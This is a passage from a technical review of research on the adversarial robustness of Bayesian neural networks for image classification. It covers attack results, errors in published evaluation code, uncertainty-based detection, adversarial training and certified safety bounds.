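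Carbone and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings. Among the HMC networks, both the more accurate ones and the wider ones changed their predictions less under FGSM. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less robust, and variational BNNs gave mixed results. The attack strength differed between the three groups, so the comparison shows trends within each group but not which group was most robust.

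In the conference version of the paper, Carbone and colleagues add that FGSM and PGD worked well against deep ensembles, which average several ordinary networks trained separately, so averaging alone is not enough. They argue that the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, is also not enough because it makes the networks differ along the manifold, whereas cancellation needs them to differ across it.

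The 2022 paper contains a more direct test, close to the toy example above. Bortolussi and colleagues generated regression data on the line x₁ = x₂ in the plane and trained networks with one hidden layer. These are the average sizes of the slope across the line, measured at 70 points on it:

| Hidden units | HMC, σ = 0.4 | HMC, σ = 0.1 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
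| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line was between 1.2 and 1.6 throughout. The BNNs' slopes across the line were clearly smaller than the ordinary network's, as the theorem predicts. However, the ordinary network's slope also fell by more than two-thirds as the network got wider, so averaging does not explain the whole effect. Bortolussi and colleagues noticed this too. Assuming more noise in the targets (a larger σ) spreads out the posterior, and this usually gave smaller slopes.

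They also repeated the attacks on images and added the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results for Fashion-MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, were:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

The BNNs kept more of their accuracy, but their gradients were evidently still useful to the attack. In 2020, an HMC network of the same width had kept 82.6% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice the limit in the later test. Either the two networks differed in some important way or the earlier attack was weak.

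Bortolussi and colleagues then tried ZOO, a gradient-free attack, and BNNs again did better than ordinary networks. But ZOO only estimates the same gradient without backpropagation. If the gradient is close to zero, ZOO fails for the same reason PGD does, so its failure adds little evidence that BNNs are robust.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) had already reported a more successful attack that uses no gradients. Wicker and Laurenti also worked on both theorem papers. The attack is a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of random changes to an image, scores each one by the loss of the BNN's averaged prediction, then combines and mutates the best. Against HMC networks, it found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. A transfer attack from an ordinary substitute network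 also beat PGD on MNIST.

Yuan and colleagues report that the HMC networks were still more robust than ordinary ones usually are. But PGD ran for only five steps, and the results show that part of the measured robustness came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples. The 2022 paper cites this study but reports only ZOO among the gradient-free attacks.

### How far the argument reaches

A zero gradient describes the score at one point, while an attacker on MNIST may change each pixel by 0.3. To see the difference, add a curved term to every model in the toy example:

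f(u, v) = u + b·v − 20v²

The average slope across the line is still zero at points on it, but at v = 0.3 the average score has fallen from 1 to −0.8, so the BNN gives the wrong label. The average slope is also nonzero just off the line. At v = 0.01 it is −0.4, and PGD with a random start would follow it to an adversarial example.

Neither paper gives a distance over which the average gradient must stay small. In Bortolussi and colleagues' line experiment, the Gaussian process had zero slope on the line but not away from it. Some kernels give more protection if the data lie in a flat subspace. With a pure dot-product kernel, a move at right angles to the subspace does not change the average prediction. With a Gaussian kernel, such a move shrinks the average score towards zero but never changes its sign. The kernels of ordinary wide networks also depend on the length of the input, which grows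 with such a move, so this guarantee does not carry over to them.

A second gap is that Carbone and colleagues have the attacker average the loss gradients of the separate networks, although the BNN's label comes from the averaged prediction. The average of the loss gradients can even point in the opposite direction to the loss gradient of the averaged prediction. For cross-entropy, one network's loss gradient is the negative gradient of its probability for the true label, divided by that probability. Averaging these loss gradients therefore gives the most weight to networks that are already wrong.

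For example, suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%. A change to the input lowers the first probability at a rate of 0.5 and raises the second at a rate of 0.02. The average probability falls at a rate of 0.24, so the change helps the attacker. But the average of the two loss gradients is about −0.75, so an attacker who followed it would move the input in the opposite direction.

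Carbone and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and the 2022 paper defines its attack in the same way. The difference has no effect at points in the subspace in the Gaussian-process limit. The slope perpendicular to the subspace is independent of the score there, so both versions of the gradient average to zero in that direction. The problem arises for finite networks and for points off the manifold, which any real attack involves.

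Real BNNs also average a limited number of draws. If the BNN stores 100 sets of weights and reuses them, its average slope across the manifold is about a tenth as large as a single network's, not zero. Small slopes add up when there are many pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out for ordinary networks. If an image can leave the manifold in 700 directions, one per pixel, and the slope in each has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the posterior, averaging 100 draws reduces this to 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction then still shifts the averaged score by about 2.8. Neither paper calculates how many draws would be enough.

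The prior matters because the data do not constrain slopes across the manifold. If the prior for b in the toy example were centred on 5 instead of zero, no amount of data on the line would correct it, and the averaged model would be as easy to attack as a single one. Carbone and colleagues expected no major deviation unless the prior was too informative. The 2022 proof covers independent Gaussian priors with a mean of zero, which are the usual choice. It does not cover a prior taken from an already trained network, a recent practice that Feng and colleagues mention. Such a prior would probably carry over that network's slopes.

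A wide prior has a drawback too, because it allows steeper slopes in each network and so requires more draws to cancel them. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment with variational BNNs in which narrow priors gave better robustness than wide ones but a poorer fit to the data.

An approximate posterior can break the cancellation even if the prior is symmetric. Variational inference often settles around one good solution and underestimates the spread. In the toy example, it might return values of b between 4.9 and 5.1. These models all fit the data perfectly, but their average slope is 5. Both theorem papers acknowledge that they have no guarantee for such approximations, and the 2022 paper suggests that a variational BNN with too little spread behaves much like an ordinary network. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues support this, since PGD worked better the rougher the approximation was. The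 roughest method stays close to ordinary training, and PGD reduced networks trained with it to about 10% accuracy on MNIST.

Carbone and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a trained BNN is to the conditions of their theorem. In the conference version, they state that the result gives no guarantee for BNNs trained on finite data and that other kinds of attack may still fool these networks.

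## Bayesian neural networks under corrected attacks

The cancellation theorem gives no guarantee for real Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), so only tests can show whether they resist attack. Many early tests gave encouraging results. Some measured how often the predicted label stayed the same under attack. Others accepted that the label could change and measured whether the network's uncertainty could be used to detect the attack. Researchers later broke the best-known detector with an adaptive attack and traced several of the other results to errors in the attack code.

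### Dropout uncertainty as an alarm

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* uses Monte Carlo dropout. It classifies an image 50 times with different units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary:

U(x) = average of ‖pₜ‖² − ‖average of pₜ‖²

Here pₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. If every run gives the same output, U is zero. Feinman and colleagues hoped that U would catch attacked images that lie close to real images of the wrong class, which a density estimate might miss. They combined U with a density estimate based on the network's internal features. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10 at telling attacked images from ordinary and randomly noisy ones.

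One of their results already pointed to a weakness. They ran an iterative attack that either stopped as soon as the label changed or continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the network was more uncertain about the attacked image than about the original in 83% of cases when the attack stopped early, but in only 4% when it continued. An attack that pushes an image far enough into the wrong class can make the runs agree again.

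Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked the uncertainty detector directly. The detector caught 75% of their standard attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an eleventh class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They blamed the attack's objective. The uncertainty is calculated from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting of the size of the change against the other goals worked.

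Their next attack dropped the uncertainty term. They fixed several different dropout patterns, each of which gave an ordinary network, and searched for one change to the input that made all the networks return the same wrong label. When the networks agree, the uncertainty U is close to zero, so the change fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The corrected attack needed larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 for an unprotected network to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner explained that fooling many random networks at once is about as hard as making an adversarial example that transfers to an unseen network. Of the ten detectors they tested, the Bayesian one was the only one they described as "not completely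 broken".

### Entropy and mutual information

Smith and Gal argued that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared the entropy of the averaged prediction with the mutual information between the weights and the label:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

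Suppose that two draws of the weights both give a digit a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. The entropy of their average prediction is one bit, but the mutual information is zero because the two predictions are the same. If one draw instead gives a 100% chance of a 1 and the other a 100% chance of a 7, both measures equal one bit. Mutual information should therefore cause fewer false alarms than entropy on digits that are ambiguous but have not been attacked.

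They supported this with blends of two MNIST digits. Blending the pixels produced images unlike any digit in the middle of the blend, and the mutual information rose there. Blending the latent variables of an autoencoder produced plausible but ambiguous digits, and the mutual information stayed roughly constant. Entropy rose in both cases. They also showed that Feinman and colleagues' variance measure is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may be why it worked fairly well.

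Smith and Gal pointed out that an attacker who aims only for a confident wrong answer also evades detection by mutual information. The formula implies that the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, a bound also used in Gal and Smith's proof. If an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 99% in a two-class task, the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits.

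Smith and Gal's main test used photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with dropout and averaged 20 runs. With pixel changes of up to 10 levels out of 255, mutual information detected an iterative attack with an AUROC of 0.71. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, so the network was usually more confident about attacked images than about the others. Against FGSM, neither measure did much better than guessing. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, and they attributed its weakness to its crude approximation to the posterior.

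A Gaussian process's uncertainty is smoother than a dropout network's, which makes the Gaussian process easier to attack with gradients. Grosse, Smith and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process classifier as a substitute for a BNN in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). They found that its confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when its answer was wrong.

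### Attacks made on a different network

Some reports of high robust accuracy did not involve a direct attack on the BNN. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested several variational BNNs on photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, PGD reduced an ordinary CNN to 2.4% accuracy, while the BNNs kept 73% to 79%.

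However, they created the adversarial images on the ordinary CNN and then tested the BNNs on the same images. The paper lists PGD as a white-box attack, which it was for the CNN, but for the BNNs it was a transfer attack. The comparison did not include a second, separately trained CNN, which might also have resisted many of these images. On a two-class task, finding airplanes in satellite images, the BNNs kept only 21% to 28% even against the transferred attack.

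In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Uchendu and colleagues (2021) claimed a smaller benefit, which Feng and colleagues describe as a marginal improvement over ordinary networks for two large designs trained with variational inference. Neither group released its code. A 2021 doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

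### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues looked for papers that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not already been refuted. They found four: Smith and Gal's paper, the two papers on the cancellation theorem, and one by Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) on training more robust BNNs. The code for all four contained errors that made the results look better than they were.

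All four applied the softmax function twice. An ordinary network usually outputs raw scores, and standard attack software turns them into probabilities with a softmax. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it has already applied a softmax. A second one pushes the probabilities closer together. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% for the true class becomes 23%. The loss can then vary only between about 1.5 and 2.5, however right or wrong the network is, which weakens the attack.

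The code for the theorem papers also averaged the gradients of the separate networks, which can send the attack in the wrong direction, as the example with two conflicting networks showed.

In the same code, some scores were large enough to cause rounding errors. If the leading class is ahead by 200, every other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Feng and colleagues found that this affected a large fraction of the images, so some of the zero gradients in these experiments came from rounding rather than from cancellation across the posterior. To fix this, they divided the scores by 100 while creating the attack, which reduces a lead of 200 to 2 and gives a usable gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the original network.

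Zhang, Hua and colleagues computed each gradient from a single random draw of the weights instead of averaging over many draws. Their PGD step size was also tens of thousands of times larger than the permitted change, so every step pushed pixels to their limits and the attack could not make fine adjustments.

Smith and Gal's code had two further problems. One involved batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. The layer uses the statistics of the current batch of images during training, but should use stored averages at test time. The code left it in training mode and processed ordinary, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. The statistics of each batch could therefore reveal which kind of image it contained, which a detector would not be told in real use.

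The other problem affected the noisy images used as harmless examples. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which destroyed most of the picture and made all the noisy images look alike. The network's predictions on these images had very low uncertainty, so its predictions on the attacked images seemed uncertain by comparison.

### The published results after correction

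With the errors fixed, the robust accuracies reported in the theorem papers for MNIST collapsed. These are the results at the usual L-infinity limit of 0.3:

| BNN | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported accuracy of 97.0% under PGD was higher than the 95.9% that Feng and colleagues measured for the HMC network on unaltered images. It was also higher than the accuracy under FGSM, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

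The network of Zhang, Hua and colleagues was already less accurate under the original attack code. At a perturbation limit of 0.16, where they had claimed the largest benefit, correcting the code reduced its accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%. At 0.3, its accuracy fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

To test the cat and dog detector, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more images, whereas a working detector would have raised it. Mutual information did no better than entropy. They then started from an attack on the network with dropout switched off and used further steps to lower the uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

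### New tests of four kinds of BNN

Correcting old code shows that earlier evidence was unreliable, but better-trained BNNs might still be robust. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that approximates the posterior over the functions the networks compute instead of over their weights. The attacker knew the whole model and used ten draws of the weights for each of 40 PGD steps. The BNN averaged its predictions over 100 draws.

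These are the results for a small CNN, with L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST:

| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 6.73% |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 5.37% |
| Variational | 99.21% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 5.50% |
| Function-space | 99.27% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 5.45% |
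| Ordinary | 99.34% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 8.02% |

The ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN under PGD, although all these accuracies are below the 10% expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-18, which is too big for HMC. The other three methods had 93% to 95% accuracy on unaltered images and 4% to 5% under PGD at 8/255. Their accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, was 26% to 44%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested considerable robustness.

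BNNs that fail completely at the standard limit could still do better than ordinary networks against smaller changes. Feng and colleagues tested a range of smaller limits and varied the training settings. Robust accuracy at these limits depended heavily on the settings and the random seed, and the BNNs had no clear lead over ordinary networks.

The HMC result matters most for the theory because HMC should come closest to the exact posterior. But the run described in the paper's appendix was short, with 10,000 training images, 100 discarded draws and 100 kept draws, each taking 20 steps of size 0.001. Successive draws may have stayed close together, in which case the average would not have covered much of the posterior. The appendix also gives an accuracy of about 96%, not the 99.26% in the results, so it may describe a different run. The experiment is strong evidence about BNNs that people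 can train in practice, but weaker evidence about an exact posterior.

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of the theorem that gradients vanish on the data manifold in the limit of unlimited data, but not the theorem itself. They also leave open whether larger HMC networks would be robust, since their own had only about 100,000 weights.

Several of their recommendations for testing BNNs amount to avoiding the errors described above. They also recommend that if an attack still fails at a larger limit, the tester should attack a single network with fixed weights from the posterior. This can show whether the randomness is causing the attack to fail.

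### Attacking the label and the uncertainty together

A BNN that gets attacked images wrong could still be useful if it were unsure about them. To test this, Feng and colleagues designed PGD+, which has two stages:

1. Take 40 steps that move the prediction away from the BNN's original label.
2. Starting from the result, take 40 steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction, staying within the permitted distance of the original image.

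The attacker does not need to know the true label. PGD+ worked better than both an 80-step attack on accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

The test set was half unaltered images and half attacked ones. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% of the set in steps of one percentage point, and measured accuracy on the rest each time. The average selective accuracy is the mean of these accuracies. If the classifier gets every unaltered image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% by the time it has rejected half the set. The worst possible detector rejects the unaltered images first, so accuracy falls to zero. Rejecting images at random keeps accuracy at 50%.

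Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the ceiling and 12.5% as the floor, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The relationship is actually curved, because a perfect detector that has rejected a share r of the images has an accuracy of 0.5/(1 − r), up to r = 0.5. Averaging over all rejection rates gives a ceiling of about 84.7% and a floor of about 15.3%. The difference is small, but some results below are almost exactly at the corrected floor.

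They also tested the detection of shifted data, a common use of BNNs. Here the other half of the test set came from a different dataset. For example, a network trained on digits saw pictures of clothing, which it should have rejected. PGD altered only these foreign images, to make the network more certain about them. The table gives the average selective accuracy for both tasks:

| Task | HMC | Dropout | Variational | Function-space |
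|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD+ | 60.2% | 27.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | 41.3% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD+ | – | 19.7% | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| MNIST or clothing | 47.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST or digits | 45.1% | 21.4% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10 or house numbers | – | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.2% |

All the methods scored 75% to 84% on the shifted data without an attack. Under attack, the three approximate methods rejected almost all the genuine images before the foreign ones. An uncertainty threshold would then be worse than no threshold, because it would discard the images that the network could classify correctly.

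HMC did much better. Its 60.2% on MNIST means that its uncertainty was still of some use for detecting attacks, although it labelled almost none of the attacked images correctly. Its other scores were somewhat below those of random rejection. HMC may have done better because its draws differ more from one another, which makes it harder to find a single change that works against all of them. If so, an attack that uses more than ten draws per step might lower its scores.

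Even ordinary PGD, which attacks only the label, made the three approximate methods perform much worse than random rejection. This fits the earlier finding that dropout networks become more certain when an attack continues past the decision boundary. Under FGSM, which takes a single step, uncertainty remained a useful signal.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

Later work gives the attacker more control over a BNN's output. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes two kinds of attack. One moves an average under the posterior predictive distribution, such as the expected value of a product, towards a chosen target. The other changes the whole predictive distribution, including its spread, to resemble one the attacker has chosen.

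Both attacks need unbiased gradients from a limited number of draws. The first attack's gradient contains the product of two averages, so the attacker estimates each average from a separate, independent set of draws. The second's contains a ratio of averages, and estimating it from a fixed number of draws gives a biased result. The attacker corrects this bias by randomly varying the number of draws and weighting the results so that the errors cancel on average.

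They tested the attacks on a very small variational BNN trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each. Its entropy normally separated digits from images of letters. An L2 change of 0.5, a third of the limit Schott and colleagues used for ABS, removed most of this separation. Making the network unsure about digits, which causes false alarms, was easier than making it confident about letters.

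Another test used a BNN that predicts the quality of wine from chemical measurements, with the posterior sampled by a self-tuning form of HMC. An L2 change of 0.7 to the measurements raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%. An attack on the wine's predicted value worked almost as well when the attacker did not know the network's design and used a different one. These networks are far smaller than practical image classifiers, so the results do not show how well the attacks would scale.

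The same researchers, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, then turned to defence in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), which cites PGD+ as evidence that BNNs are not guaranteed to be robust and proposes modelling the attacker explicitly.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input and doesn't have to classify it correctly.

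A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an image. It counts as robust on an image if it accepts the unaltered version and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

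Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. The search for an accepted image within ε/2 of the altered one will succeed, because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the correct label.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, although the detector's accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

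The search in step 2 is far too slow to use with a neural network, so the theorem does not give a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that robust classification is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. For instance, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but does much worse on new ones. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a record-breaking classifier, the detector is therefore either a major breakthrough or, more probably, was tested too weakly.

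Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. They included two discussed earlier:

| Detector, on CIFAR-10 | Claimed limit | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Li and colleagues (deep Bayes) | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

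The claimed accuracies are Tramèr's cautious estimates from the published error rates. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector. Papers that report only an AUROC do not give enough information for this check.

The comparison has to use current classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a claim that a detector exceeds this at 16/255 would now deserve suspicion. A lower figure might be correct, because the theorem allows a detector to withstand changes up to twice as large as a classifier can. Certified defences fit this pattern closely, as in Tramèr's comparison of a detector that had 37% certified accuracy at 8/255 and a classifier that had 39% at 4/255.

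## Bayesian networks trained or certified to resist attack

Ordinary training does not make BNNs robust, as Feng and colleagues found, nor does it make standard networks robust. Researchers have therefore tried training BNNs on adversarial examples and proving bounds on their robustness, the two methods that work for standard networks. To show that the distribution over weights helps, they need a BNN that is more robust than a single network trained the same way, and preferably more robust than an ensemble that takes as much compute to run.

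### Adversarial training with a distribution over weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with variational inference. Each weight has its own Gaussian, and training chooses the means and standard deviations that maximise

Σᵢ min over permitted δ of E_q[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ, θ) ] − KL( q ‖ prior )

The minimum in this objective represents the attack, and without it the objective is the usual ELBO for a BNN. The minimum is taken outside the average over weights, so the attacker has to find one change to the input that hurts the sampled networks on average. PGD searches for this change, drawing new weights as it goes, and gradient descent then updates the Gaussians. Liu and colleagues also shrank the KL term by a factor α, because the full term can be too restrictive for a small dataset or a large network. The method doubles the number of stored parameters.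 Averaging over 10 to 20 draws of the weights was enough for a stable prediction.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.035 (about 9/255), Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for an adversarially trained standard network. On 143 ImageNet classes with a limit of 0.01, the figures were 39.3% and 23.0%. A BNN trained without attacks was no more robust than an undefended network.

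The attack in these tests used a single draw of the weights for each gradient. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over many draws instead. He tested only STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs, because of problems in the published code for the other datasets. He also retuned the adversarial training of the standard network:

| STL-10 classifier | Unaltered images | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, averaged |
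|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original | 63.2% | – | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Standard, retuned | 53.9% | – | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The standard networks have no random draws, so averaging makes no difference to them.)

Adv-BNN's ten-point lead at 0.035 came from a weak attack and a poorly tuned competitor. Adv-BNN was still more accurate on unaltered images than the retuned network, but the original standard network was even more accurate and only somewhat less robust than Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN therefore looks more like a compromise between the two networks than an improvement on both. Training on averaged attacks gave a slight lead over the retuned network, but Zimmermann thought the choice of settings might explain it.

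### Keeping the sampled networks different

Networks sampled from a variational BNN are often so similar that they may share the same weaknesses. To avoid this, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, used Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several complete networks, called particles, side by side. Each update lowers the loss on attacked images and pushes particles with similar weights apart.

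They added a second term to the loss:

adversarial loss + λ | IG(x) − IG(x′) |

The information gain, IG, is the mutual information between weights and label, which Smith and Gal used to detect attacks. The idea is that a robust model should learn as much from an attacked image x′ as from the original x. If all the particles became identical, both information gains would be zero and so would the penalty, so the method needs the force that keeps the particles apart.

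Doan and colleagues used the same network designs as Adv-BNN and a PGD attack with averaged gradients:

| | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 0.035 | CIFAR-10, 0.07 | STL-10, unaltered | STL-10, 0.035 | STL-10, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% | 59.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| Information gain | 83.6% | 50.2% | 16.9% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

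The problem also appeared on CIFAR-10, where the averaged attack lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy at 0.035 from the original 45.4% to 37.7%. On STL-10, most of the new method's gain came from the information-gain term. Replacing the Gaussians with particles raised accuracy at 0.035 from 31.4% to 36.6%, and adding the term raised it to 48.2%.

These are large improvements, but there are reasons for caution. The figures for adversarial training come from Liu and colleagues' earlier work, not from the better-tuned network in Zimmermann's comment. They are also for a single network, while the new method averages several. The main comparisons do not include the obvious control, an ensemble of the same number of networks, each adversarially trained on its own.

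The attack may also have been too weak. It averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses, which works worst when the networks disagree, as they did strongly here. Attacks made on one particle at a limit of 0.015 reduced that particle's accuracy to 0%, while the other particles still classified most of the images correctly. If that 0% covers all the test images and not just the successful attacks, the individual networks have no robustness of their own, and the ensemble's robustness depends on how well the attacker handles the average. Doan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with a black-box attack, which did much less damage than PGD. That rules out useless gradients but does not show that PGD was close to the best attack, a limitation shared with the deep Bayes and JEM evaluations.

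The proof in the title does not settle the matter. It bounds the difference between the error rates on original and attacked images by

1 − E[ exp( r − λ | IG(x) − IG(x′) | ) ]

where r is higher the more closely the predictions on x and x′ agree. The information-gain term can only make the exponential smaller and the bound looser, so the bound is tightest when λ is zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect the new term to help. It also applies only to the attacked images that go into it, and says nothing about a better attack.

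### Intervals for the weights as well as the pixels

A certificate covers every attack within its limit. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get one for a standard network. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take, works out the range each unit in the first layer can reach, and continues layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

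*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended this to weights that also vary within a range. Each unit adds up products of a weight and an input. When both lie in intervals, the smallest and largest products occur at combinations of the intervals' endpoints, so four multiplications per connection are enough to find them. A second version carries linear bounds through the network instead of intervals, which gives tighter results but took about five times as long in one test.

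The quantity they bound is called probabilistic safety. It is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every permitted input:

P_safe = Prob_θ( f_θ(x′) is safe for all permitted x′ )

For example, suppose a single neuron outputs w·x, an output above 0.45 means the correct class, and the attacker can move x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The worst case is x = 0.9, so w is safe if it is above 0.5, and P_safe is 97.7%.

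Nobody can solve for the safe weights of a real network like this. Instead, the algorithm draws a weight, say 1.1, and tests a range around it, such as 0.6 to 1.6. Multiplying the ends of this range by 0.9 and 1.1 gives 0.54, 0.66, 1.44 and 1.76. All four products are above 0.45, so the whole range is safe. The posterior gives this range a probability of 93.7%, which is a proven lower bound on P_safe. If the algorithm had drawn 0.7, it would have tested 0.2 to 1.2 and discarded that range, because 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.18, which is below 0.45. Further draws can add more safe ranges and raise the bound.

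### Corrected bounds, and why they shrink

With many weights, each range becomes a box with one side per weight. The probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, and the probabilities of separate boxes add up. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the 2020 code instead added up each weight's probabilities across the boxes and then multiplied the sums, which can greatly overstate the result. Suppose there are two weights, and one box covers the lower half of both distributions and another the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 25%, so the total is 50%, but the code would have returned 100%. The method was correct, but the published safety figures from that code are unreliable.

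Batten and colleagues reran the method with the error fixed. They also improved it by enlarging each box until the safety check failed, and by extending it further in directions where the network's gradient suggested there was room. These are average lower bounds on P_safe for MNIST, with L-infinity limits:

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Limit | Fixed boxes, corrected | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
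| 1 × 128 units | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 1024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The limits on changes to the image are very small. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, whereas the usual MNIST limit is 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 network with 72% accuracy, the bound was 35.6%, but the stated limit is 0, which allows no change to the image, so this figure is not evidence of resistance to any attack.

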